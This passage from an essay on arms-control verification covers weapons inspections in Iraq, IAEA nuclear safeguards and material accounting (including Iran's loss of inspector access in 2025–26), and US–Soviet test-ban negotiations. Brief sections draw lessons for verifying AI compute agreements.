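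The August documents also embarrassed UNSCOM, which had reported in June that the remaining doubts about missiles and chemical weapons did not suggest that Iraq was hiding anything, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, a summary from the time. By October it had told the Council that it had to revise some of its assessments (UNSCOM 1995).

### Al Dawrah

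Unlike Al Hakam, the vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, on the edge of Baghdad, did not look odd. A foreign company had built it around 1980 to make vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease, a livestock infection common in Iraq. In 1990 the weapons programme took over the plant, suspended the vaccine work, put up a few partitions and produced botulinum toxin.

Inspectors visited repeatedly from September 1991. They recognised that the equipment could make warfare agents, but saw no changes to the original design and concluded that the factory was legitimate. They did not test the equipment thoroughly, and they learned the truth only when Iraq confessed in August 1995. Later tests found anthrax in three pieces of equipment, and UNSCOM did not believe Iraq's explanation. At a third site, an agricultural research centre at Al Fudaliyah, Iraq had made another poison, aflatoxin, with almost no alterations.

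Greater powers of access would not have helped at Al Dawrah, because the inspectors were already inside the right building. Iraq had done the forbidden work there for a few months, on equipment the site had for legitimate purposes, and had stopped before the inspectors arrived. Swabbing the equipment in 1991 might have revealed the work, though Iraq had cleaned its sites in anticipation of such tests.

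### Limits that inspectors could measure

The UN allowed Iraq to keep missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, so its engineers could legally go on working with much of the technology used in the banned longer-range missiles. Inspectors could easily tell that a Scud, which flies about 300 kilometres, was over the limit, but a missile with a range close to 150 kilometres was much harder to judge, especially during development. A missile's range depends on the fuel load, the weight of the warhead and how long the engine burns, and engineers can change all of these after the inspectors have watched a test.

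In 1994 UNSCOM therefore added limits on features that it could measure. It limited the diameter of liquid-fuelled missiles to 600 millimetres, because a wider body holds more fuel. It also forbade Iraq to convert its many SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles for use against ground targets. Inspectors watched for SA-2 engines with shut-off valves. The original engine had no such valve, but a ballistic missile needs one, so a valve on a tested engine showed that the engineers were building a ballistic missile. In 1997, after seeing a new Iraqi prototype, UNSCOM banned the use of any SA-2 parts in ballistic missiles.

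Iraq never formally accepted these limits, but it built no missiles that broke them until the inspectors left in December 1998. In 2001 it began work on the Al Samoud-2, which used an SA-2 engine in a body 760 millimetres wide. A tank's capacity grows with the square of its diameter, so the new body could hold about 60 per cent more per metre of length than a 600-millimetre one. Some test flights went beyond 150 kilometres. UNMOVIC still had to convene an international panel of experts to rule on the missile's range before it ordered the missiles destroyed in February 2003. Iraq had built 97 and had destroyed 72 of them under supervision by the time the inspectors withdrew. If inspectors had been in the country in 2001, they could have shown that Iraq had exceeded UNSCOM's limit just by measuring the missile's diameter.

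The contrast between the two periods is good evidence that inspection deterred Iraq, although by 2001 Iraq had also gained experience and found new foreign suppliers. The dates do not fit well with UNMOVIC's further claim that monitoring stopped Iraq's earlier secret missile projects. From 1991 Iraq worked on the J-1, a missile based on the SA-2, at declared factories, where it hid the project among permitted work and removed the parts before each inspection. Iraq said it dropped the project in May 1993, months before it accepted the monitoring plan. The inspectors did not learn of the J-1 until late 1995.

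### Spying under cover of inspection

UNSCOM relied heavily on governments for staff, aircraft, laboratories and intelligence. In 1998, governments had supplied more than 40 of the roughly 60 people in its New York office. Donations and frozen Iraqi assets funded its first five years. It had a steady income only after 1996, when it began to receive 0.8 per cent of the revenue from Iraq's supervised oil sales.

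Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spies, and it was partly right. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported, citing American officials and documents, that US intelligence had used UNSCOM for three years, without telling it, as cover for eavesdropping on Iraq's military. Technicians had hidden the listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the inspectors' remote cameras.

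The inspectors had already left Iraq by then, so the news cannot have caused their departure, but it made UNSCOM's return much harder. It also gave some support to Iraq's claim that it had kept inspectors away from its security services for fear of espionage. UNMOVIC acknowledged a "strong perception" that the United States, and to a lesser extent Britain, had compromised its predecessor. Iraq had reason to worry, because an inspector's notes on the locations of a government's leaders and command posts are just as useful for choosing bombing targets.

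UNMOVIC's founders tried to repair the damage by changing who paid the inspectors. Nearly all of them were now UN employees, whose contracts required them to answer to the UN alone. They came from a trained reserve of people from more than 50 countries. UNMOVIC still received a share of Iraq's oil income, which it used to buy most of its own equipment. It still accepted intelligence from governments, but only through one office, and it gave none back.

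UNMOVIC also changed the laboratory rules because of a dispute in 1998. One national laboratory had found traces of the nerve agent VX on fragments of Iraqi warheads, and Iraq, which had received none of the samples, rejected the result. When three laboratories tested other fragments, only one found a possible trace of nerve agent, and that laboratory could not identify it as VX. UNMOVIC's rules required at least two laboratories to test each sample and gave Iraq a portion of its own. UNMOVIC's independence may have left it short of weapons expertise, since it conceded in 2006 that its staff needed more.

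### Proving a negative

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons, including missiles, chemical munitions and, by its own account, its whole biological arsenal. It also destroyed many of the records. The Council had ordered Iraq to destroy its weapons under supervision. By doing so alone, Iraq removed the evidence that it had broken the rules in April and that it was obeying them by the autumn.

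The inspectors could rarely check what Iraq said afterwards. Iraq showed them blocks of metal and said that these had once been 15,000 rockets. It had no production records for most of its biological agents, so it estimated how much it had made and calculated from that how much growth medium it must have used. To make the figures balance, it reported that thieves had taken about 700 kilograms of peptone, one of the media, from a school. UNSCOM did not believe this. It also calculated that at least 520 kilograms of yeast extract were missing, enough to grow three times as much anthrax as Iraq had declared.

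In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that it still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, saying the Security Council had made Iraq responsible for disclosure, since Iraq controlled the evidence. It had good reason to be wary. In July an inspector had found a document suggesting that Iraq had used some 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it claimed, and Iraqi officials had taken it from her team. But if Iraq had burned its other records, no amount of cooperation could satisfy the inspectors. UNMOVIC later called proving the negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections".

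In February 2003 Iraq began excavating the site where it said it had destroyed the 157 biological bombs. Together with earlier finds, the remains accounted for 128 of them before the inspectors had to leave.

### What the search after the invasion found

American and British leaders based much of their case for war on gaps in Iraq's accounts, which they treated as evidence of hidden weapons. After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles. UNMOVIC concluded in 2006 that Iraq had declared the vast majority of the chemical weapons it still had in 1991 and had destroyed them under supervision. All the bulk biological agents also appeared to have been eliminated in 1991. The Americans agreed with UNSCOM that only two of the imported missiles were missing.

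The search also showed that UNSCOM had been right to reject the story that the "lost" peptone was stolen. A former member of the biological programme told the Iraq Survey Group that about 550 kilograms of it had gone into anthrax that Iraq made before the 1991 war and never declared. Several sources also said that Al Hakam's later work on a harmless relative of anthrax had been a cover for keeping its equipment, but the Iraq Survey Group found no direct evidence that Iraq had used its home-made growth media to produce anthrax after 1991. The missing material was a sign of undeclared past work, though many people had taken it as a sign that Iraq still had weapons.

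The inspectors made two errors of judgement. Until 1995 they trusted Iraq's declarations too much, above all at Al Dawrah, and afterwards they could not regain confidence in Iraq, although it had largely disarmed. In 1999 UNSCOM wrote that it had "no confidence" that Iraq had destroyed all its biological agents. This was an honest description of the evidence, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding that some agents remained. UNMOVIC concluded that the inspections had largely succeeded. It had an interest in saying so, but its conclusion is still convincing because a search team sent by the government that had gone to war over the weapons did not find them.

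### When permitted and prohibited work look alike

The problem inspectors faced at Al Dawrah would be more acute in a data centre, because a developer can switch its chips to prohibited work without putting up partitions or having to clean away spores. A compute threshold could serve as a proxy for dangerous abilities, as the 600-millimetre limit did for missile range. It would catch some harmless projects, and inspectors would have to revise it as engineers learned to build more capable systems below the threshold.

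Checking a company's computing power against its declared use would be harder than checking Iraq's growth media was. Iraq's purchases exposed it because its hospitals could have used only a small part of 42 tonnes. A large AI company can plausibly say that it needs almost any amount of computing power to serve its customers. If neither the building nor the amount of computing power shows what work the chips had done, inspectors would need other evidence.

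## Nuclear safeguards: accounting for material, and the loss of access in Iran

The IAEA has built its inspections around uranium and plutonium, which it can weigh. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to make nuclear weapons and accepts the IAEA's checks, known as safeguards. Safeguards inspectors keep a running account of the material, much like auditors at a bank, whereas inspectors in Iraq had to reconstruct what had happened to weapons years earlier. The IAEA (2025) reports that it carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

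### Declarations, seals and visits

The standard arrangement is a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which a state declares all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Each plant keeps a ledger of what it receives, ships, produces and loses, and the government sends the Agency reports based on these ledgers. The government also submits the design of each plant. Under the current rules, the first notice is due when the government decides to build, so that inspectors can plan where they will need to measure.

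The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* describes how inspectors test these records. They compare the plant's ledger with the government's reports, then compare both with the material itself. They count and weigh containers, measure the gamma rays and neutrons the contents give off, and send small samples to a laboratory. When the operator takes stock of everything in the plant, usually once a year, inspectors check the result.

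Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, although it does not stop them from doing so. Cameras record movements around stores and reactors, and some systems send their data to the Agency's headquarters in Vienna. If the seals are intact and the recordings have no gaps, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements. They call this continuity of knowledge. Once they lose it, they have to find and measure the material again.

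Most visits are routine inspections, though the Agency can make some of them without notice or on random dates. A state might hide missing material by substituting dummy fuel, or by borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave. Inspectors can counter the borrowing by visiting both plants at the same time. Some plants enrich uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines whose design is commercially and militarily sensitive. Inspectors there have a form of managed access, which lets them enter the centrifuge hall at short notice, but only a limited number of times and for agreed tasks.

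Inspectors also wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths. Laboratories can then measure the enrichment of uranium in single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The method is so sensitive that the sampling team first swipes their own hands and clothes, in case they have carried particles in from another site.

### How much, and how soon

Inspectors cannot account for every gram of nuclear material, so the Agency had to decide how large a loss matters. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing, so it is not the smallest amount that can explode.

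The Agency also estimated how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. It then set goals for how soon inspectors should detect a loss, which the IAEA gave in the 2001 edition of the glossary:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
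| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent of it, and the Agency calls uranium highly enriched if it contains 20 per cent or more.

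The goals in the table's first two rows are longer than the times beside them. An inspector who met the one-month goal could still learn of a theft of plutonium metal after the thieves had shaped it into bomb parts, although they would also need time to move the metal and assemble the bomb. The goals were a compromise from the start. An advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The Agency may also accept longer detection times in a state where it has found no sign of secret nuclear work.

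### Material unaccounted for

At the end of each accounting period, inspectors work out the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 900 and ships 850. It should have 250 kilograms left. If the stocktaking finds 246, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 4 kilograms.

In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, because staff can count the assemblies. Plants that handle powders and liquids nearly always have some MUF, because every measurement has an error and material sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste. Inspectors have to judge whether a shortfall is larger than these causes can explain.

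They do this with the standard error of the MUF, a measure of how far the result typically strays from the truth. If nothing is missing, chance alone will push the MUF above 1.645 standard errors in 5 per cent of cases. An inspector who accepts 5 per cent of false alarms can therefore set the alarm at that level. To trigger the alarm with 95 per cent probability, a real loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is then

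1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 standard errors

For a loss of 8 kilograms, the standard error must be no more than 8 ÷ 3.29, or about 2.4 kilograms.

Large plants cannot come close to that. The Agency's standard for a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel is an uncertainty of 1 per cent, which is 80 kilograms a year for a big plant that may process 8 tonnes of plutonium. The smallest reliably detectable loss is therefore about 263 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs. With the alarm set as above, a theft of 8 kilograms would trigger it only about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than it would go off if nothing had been stolen.

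Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group in Washington, examined the problem at real plants in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). He cited a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who put the figure for the Rokkasho plant in Japan at 246 kilograms. The Agency had once used a looser target, based on what its instruments could detect, but had dropped it by 1991. Lyman suspected that the Agency did this partly to hide an embarrassing number.

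If the same plant took stock twelve times a year, it would process about 670 kilograms between balances, and the smallest detectable loss would fall to about 22 kilograms. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and a full stocktaking is expensive because it normally requires stopping work and emptying the equipment.

Lyman also described a real discrepancy that took years to resolve. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, the MUF had reached about 69 kilograms of plutonium by 1994. The operator believed that the missing powder was stuck inside the equipment, but the instrument used to measure it had an error of about 15 per cent. The Agency wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, but the operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The clean-up cost $100 million and took until late 1996, when the operator reported that less than 10 kilograms remained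 unexplained.

Japan admitted in 2003 that a neighbouring plant had a shortfall of 206 kilograms of plutonium, which had built up since 1977. It later attributed all but 59 kilograms to waste and radioactive decay, but Lyman doubted that anyone could know those figures so precisely. At Britain's Thorp plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium for eight months before the accounting staff noticed the loss, ahead of the safety staff.

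None of these cases is known to have involved theft, and the Thorp plutonium never left the building. They are still good evidence for Lyman's view that accounting alone cannot protect a large plutonium plant. The Agency also has seals, cameras and inspectors on site, which make it harder to carry the material out, but how much they add is difficult to express as a probability. Lyman thought countries should not run such plants without much better assurance. He would also have accepted more false alarms for a better chance of detecting a theft, as airports do.

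### Choosing which containers to measure

The MUF test works against a state that lets a loss appear in its books and hopes inspectors will blame measurement error. A state could instead falsify the books by recording emptied containers as full. The MUF would then be zero, and inspectors could discover the fraud only by measuring one of the emptied containers.

They cannot measure them all, so they choose at random. The Agency's rule for the number to check is

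n = N(1 − b^(1/r))

where N is the number of containers, r is the number that the state has falsified, and b is the chance of missing all of them that the inspectors are willing to accept. The reasoning is fairly simple. If inspectors check a fifth of the containers, each falsified one has about a four-fifths chance of escaping, and the chance that all r escape is four-fifths multiplied by itself r times. The rule finds the fraction that brings this chance down to b. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, note that it only approximates the exact probability.

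Inspectors do not know how many containers have been falsified (r), but they can work out the smallest number that would be worth falsifying. If each container holds 0.8 kilograms of plutonium, a state has to empty ten to obtain 8 kilograms. If ten of 1,000 containers have been falsified, inspectors must check about 206 (n) to limit the chance of missing all ten to 10 per cent, or about 67 to limit it to 50 per cent.

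A state might respond by taking a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 containers. Inspectors would then need to check only 23 containers to have the same 90 per cent chance of picking a falsified one, but they would need an instrument that could detect that a tenth was missing. The Agency therefore divides its sample between quick tests, which show whether a container is nearly empty, and slower, more precise ones. Sampling saves less work when a state needs to tamper with fewer containers. If a single container held 8 kilograms, r would be 1 and the inspectors would have to measure 900 of the 1,000.

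### What the accounts missed in Iraq

Both formulas apply to material that a state has declared. Before 1991, inspectors regularly confirmed that Iraq's declared reactor fuel was in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre the inspectors were visiting. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings. They uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War, when the UN gave them far wider powers.

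Baker concludes that the old system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites because its designers had concentrated on declared ones, and that Iraq's near success persuaded governments to strengthen it. In 1993 the Agency began a reform called Programme 93+2, under which inspectors would check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Some measures, such as swipe sampling during ordinary inspections, needed no new legal powers. In 1997 the Agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model text for the measures that did.

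A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must report much more, including its uranium mines, some of its research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors may visit places that hold no declared material and take samples there. They can also ask to see other buildings on a nuclear site at short notice. If the Agency reviews everything it knows about the country and finds no sign of diversion or secret work, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

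The Protocol is voluntary. In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive agreements and 137 of them had the Protocol in force, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025). The Agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states. For 61 others with the Protocol, it could vouch only for the declared material because it was still checking for secret nuclear work.

Governments still bargain over this access. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia could give UN nuclear watchdog greater inspection powers* that the kingdom might accept wider inspections to help win approval for a nuclear deal with the United States. The deal is expected to let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium to nearly 20 per cent, and critics had complained that it did too little to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

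Baker found no known major failure of safeguards where the Additional Protocol was in force. This is encouraging, but the record would not include an undiscovered programme. Lyman noted that even the Agency's head of safeguards had conceded that the Protocol could not guarantee that inspectors would find every hidden site. Inspectors usually need a lead to find one, and it often comes from a government's satellites or spies.

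### North Korea and South Africa

Inspectors tested the new emphasis on complete declarations in two countries in the early 1990s and found discrepancies in both countries' first accounts of their nuclear material.

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly 1 per cent of a significant quantity, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the plant in Yongbyon. One component of plutonium decays into another element, americium, at a known rate. Chemists remove the americium when they separate the plutonium, so the amount that has built up since then shows the date of separation. The samples pointed to operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from it.

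The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium North Korea had. To find out, inspectors wanted to examine two sites that appeared on American satellite photographs and probably held waste. In February 1993 the Agency demanded a special inspection, its version of a challenge inspection. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The Agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on the country to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze of the plant. Inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002, but they never determined how much plutonium the country had.

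South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, after secretly building six nuclear bombs and taking them apart. When the inspectors compared what had gone into its enrichment plant with what had come out, some uranium-235 seemed to be missing. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme. Officials gave the inspectors years of operating records from the plant, let them interview the staff and took them to any site they asked to see. The Agency eventually concluded that it had no reason to think the declaration was incomplete, although its estimate of past production still had a margin of error.

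Similar discrepancies led to a crisis in North Korea and a long audit in South Africa, which had already given up its weapons and wanted other governments to believe it. Inspectors were able to reconstruct the history of South Africa's secret programme with the government's help, but we can infer little from this about their chances against a government that resists. In North Korea, they detected the lie within months, but detecting it made almost no difference to the outcome.

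### Iran before the strikes

The Agency's longest dispute has been with Iran, which for a few years was also the country inspectors watched most closely. In a 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, enough for power stations, and to keep only a small stock. In return the other governments lifted many sanctions. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor its uranium mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which ordinary safeguards cover less closely. If Iran objected to a visit to a suspect site, a fixed procedure had to settle the matter within 24 days.

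The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the Agency had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In 2022 it removed many of the Agency's cameras. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making or where it kept them.

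Iran had also stopped following modified Code 3.1, which requires early notice of new plants. The IAEA considered this a breach of Iran's legal obligations and believed it seriously weakened the agency's ability to verify the programme. The agency had concluded that three undeclared sites had been part of an organised nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and it could not tell whether the material from them was still hidden.

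The consequences of dropping the rule became clear in June 2025. On 12 June Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of the planned visit, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), and the visit did not take place. If Iran had given notice when it decided to build the plant, the inspectors would have known its location and layout well before the war.

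### Seventeen months without a measurement

The United States joined the Israeli campaign, which lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. All inspections stopped. The Agency's last figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was 440.9 kilograms, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In a letter of 30 July, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

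Iran's parliament had meanwhile passed a law that restricted cooperation with the Agency by imposing what the *U.S. Statement* (2025) called "undue conditions". On 9 September, the Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on practical steps for resuming inspections (IAEA, 2025). Grossi told the Agency's board that by 19 November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but to none of the bombed ones.

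On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit more nuclear facilities. In September the Agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the move as largely symbolic, because China and Russia could veto any new sanctions. Grossi addressed the Council on 27 October and asked Iran for immediate access.

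He had little progress to report to his board in November. In the previous three months inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent and had escaped damage. They had not measured the highly enriched uranium for 17 months, and still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held any material. The Agency called the situation a proliferation concern and asked for "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

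### The arguments over access

At that meeting the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Their statement cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from the damaged sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The inspectors were ready to return, and only Iran could let them in. Grossi had told the Council that Iran was legally obliged to admit them.

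Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) quotes Iran's promise to resume full safeguards once "legal and actual conditions permit it". Iran also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked how the Agency would keep its information confidential. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

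The four Western governments have the better legal argument. The treaty makes no exception for a member under threat. It allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice, but Iran has chosen to stay and says it remains committed to safeguards. Iran had also been cutting back inspectors' access for years before its plants were bombed.

Iran's practical argument is harder to dismiss. An accurate declaration of where the uranium is would also be a list of targets, and the bombing began a day after Iran declared the Isfahan plant. There is no evidence that the Agency passed on anything, but Iran remembers that American intelligence used inspectors in Iraq as cover. The United States is also awkwardly placed to demand access, because it took part in the attacks that ended the inspections, is still threatening more, and left the 2015 deal while Iran was observing it. Grossi cannot offer Iran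 the assurance it is asking for, because only the United States and Israel can promise not to attack.

The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also ended regular measurement of the material it had already enriched. Before June 2025 inspectors could say how much there was, even though relations were bad. Since then governments have had to rely on intelligence. If inspectors return, they will have to find the containers, measure them, and allow for uranium that the bombing may have buried or scattered. A shortfall could mean either that Iran had hidden some of the material or that nobody could recover it, and the MUF calculation would not show which.

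### What could inspectors count in AI?

Inspectors could not account for a trained AI model as they do for uranium, because a thief can copy the files and leave the originals in place. AI chips are a closer parallel because they are separate objects, like fuel assemblies, so an inspector's count should match the records exactly.

But a count of chips, like a count of centrifuges, would measure only the capacity to do prohibited work. To learn whether anyone had done the work, inspectors would need to account for the computing itself, and as at a large plutonium plant, the small share they missed could be enough for a violation. If a data centre can perform 10^27 operations in a year and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them, the remaining 1 per cent is 10^25 operations, enough for a very large training run.

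A significant quantity would also be harder to define for compute. The figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium has lasted since the 1970s because the physics does not change, whereas a compute threshold would need regular updating, as Baker points out.

Comprehensive safeguards have also never applied to the United States or China, the countries that matter most for AI. Both are among the five recognised nuclear powers, which offer the IAEA a list of civilian facilities it may inspect and leave their weapons programmes off it. An AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would need both countries to accept checks that they have so far asked only of others.

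## The United States and the Soviet Union: two rivals inspecting each other

The two largest nuclear powers kept the IAEA away from their weapons, but in 1988 they began letting each other's inspectors in to count missiles. They had been arguing about inspections for 30 years, since they first tried to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. Those talks failed in 1963, with the Soviet Union offering three inspections a year and the United States asking for seven.

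### Earthquakes and explosions

Governments wanted a test ban largely because radioactive fallout from tests in the open air alarmed the public. Such tests are easy to detect from a distance. In September 1957, however, the United States exploded a bomb underground in Nevada without releasing any radioactive debris. The test, called Rainier, had a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT. Far from the site, the only evidence of an underground test is a tremor, and earthquakes cause tremors too.

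American, British and Soviet scientists met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work on this problem. Rainier was the only underground nuclear test they had data from, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). The scientists agreed on one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, the ground should drop first at some stations.

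In practice, background vibrations often hid the first movement. The Western scientists also pointed out that switching a few wires at a station would make a rise appear as a fall, so they did not want to depend on stations run by the country under suspicion.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that about 650 would be needed to identify most one-kiloton explosions. The conference settled on a British plan for about 170, which the experts expected to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

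Two American findings in 1959 made the task look much harder. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, used new test data to estimate that there would be 700 to 3,000 doubtful events a year, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. Albert Latter, of the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity might make its signal 300 times weaker. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to cheat.

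Latter's theory was sound, but an American panel thought a tenfold reduction was more realistic. Cavities also proved hard to build. In 1962 the United States planned one for a test of only 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting on the cavity.

Romney's estimate was badly wrong. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes they might mistake for a five-kiloton test was roughly zero. Part of the error lay in converting a tremor's magnitude, m, into a yield in kilotons, Y. Romney apparently used this formula, based on tests in Nevada:

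m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

It makes a tremor of magnitude 4.75 equivalent to about 19 kilotons. Measurements at the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, later gave

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

By this formula, a test of only 2.5 kilotons would produce the same tremor, so even small Soviet tests were fairly easy to detect. The Americans had an early hint of this in 1960, when Soviet scientists told them that 660 tons of TNT exploded in Central Asia had shaken the ground as much as a five-kiloton nuclear test would in Nevada. The claim was probably true, but Latter did not accept it because it came without supporting details.

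Seismologists also found a better test than the first movement of the ground. In a 1963 study, earthquakes typically produced waves along the earth's surface five to ten times stronger than those from explosions. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, long after the negotiations had ended, monitoring from a distance had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963.

### Three inspections or seven

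The chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, explained how the United States calculated the number of inspections it wanted in a letter preserved as *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963). The United States wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had said there were no more than 60 such events a year on their territory, which would mean 12 inspections. The Americans thought there could be 100, which would mean 20.

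In the autumn of 1962, Dean told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that the United States could lower its demand to between eight and ten inspections a year. Kuznetsov would not go above two or three and rejected any scientific link between events and inspections. Dean objected that a government with only two or three inspections to last 12 months would never dare to use the last one.

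The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that Dean had offered two to four inspections. President Kennedy corrected him in a *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963). The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account, notes that Dean and Kuznetsov had talked without an interpreter. In February 1963 the United States reduced its demand to seven, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

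The American figures were less closely tied to the science than Dean suggested. In 1960 the United States had wanted to inspect 30 per cent of unidentified events, which it expected to mean 20 visits. Dean's ratio was only 20 per cent, but his upper figure was still 20 visits. By August 1962 American research put the number of unidentified Soviet events of magnitude 4.75 or more at 10 to 15 a year. At Dean's ratio, that would have meant two or three inspections, the number Khrushchev was offering. But the United States had a reason to ask for more, because it now wanted to ban smaller explosions as well, and small earthquakes are more common.

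*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, calls both numbers political judgements about how much doubt each government should accept. The private American position supports this view. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified papers to show that Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five. But he needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and his military chiefs wanted to go on testing. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies and wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

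In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Kennedy's science adviser suggested getting around the deadlock by accepting Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two for the Kurile Islands alone. About three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kuriles and Kamchatka, in the far east of the country, where there were few military secrets. Wiesner thought this arrangement would deter cheating about as well as a general quota of five.

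When the final talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections. The negotiators dropped underground tests from the talks and within ten days had agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty had no provisions for verification because each government could detect such tests by national technical means. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

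### A monitoring network built before the treaty

In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide system for exchanging earthquake data. Scientists could take part before their governments had agreed on a nuclear test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union both sent experts, and a Chinese seismologist was attending by 1986.

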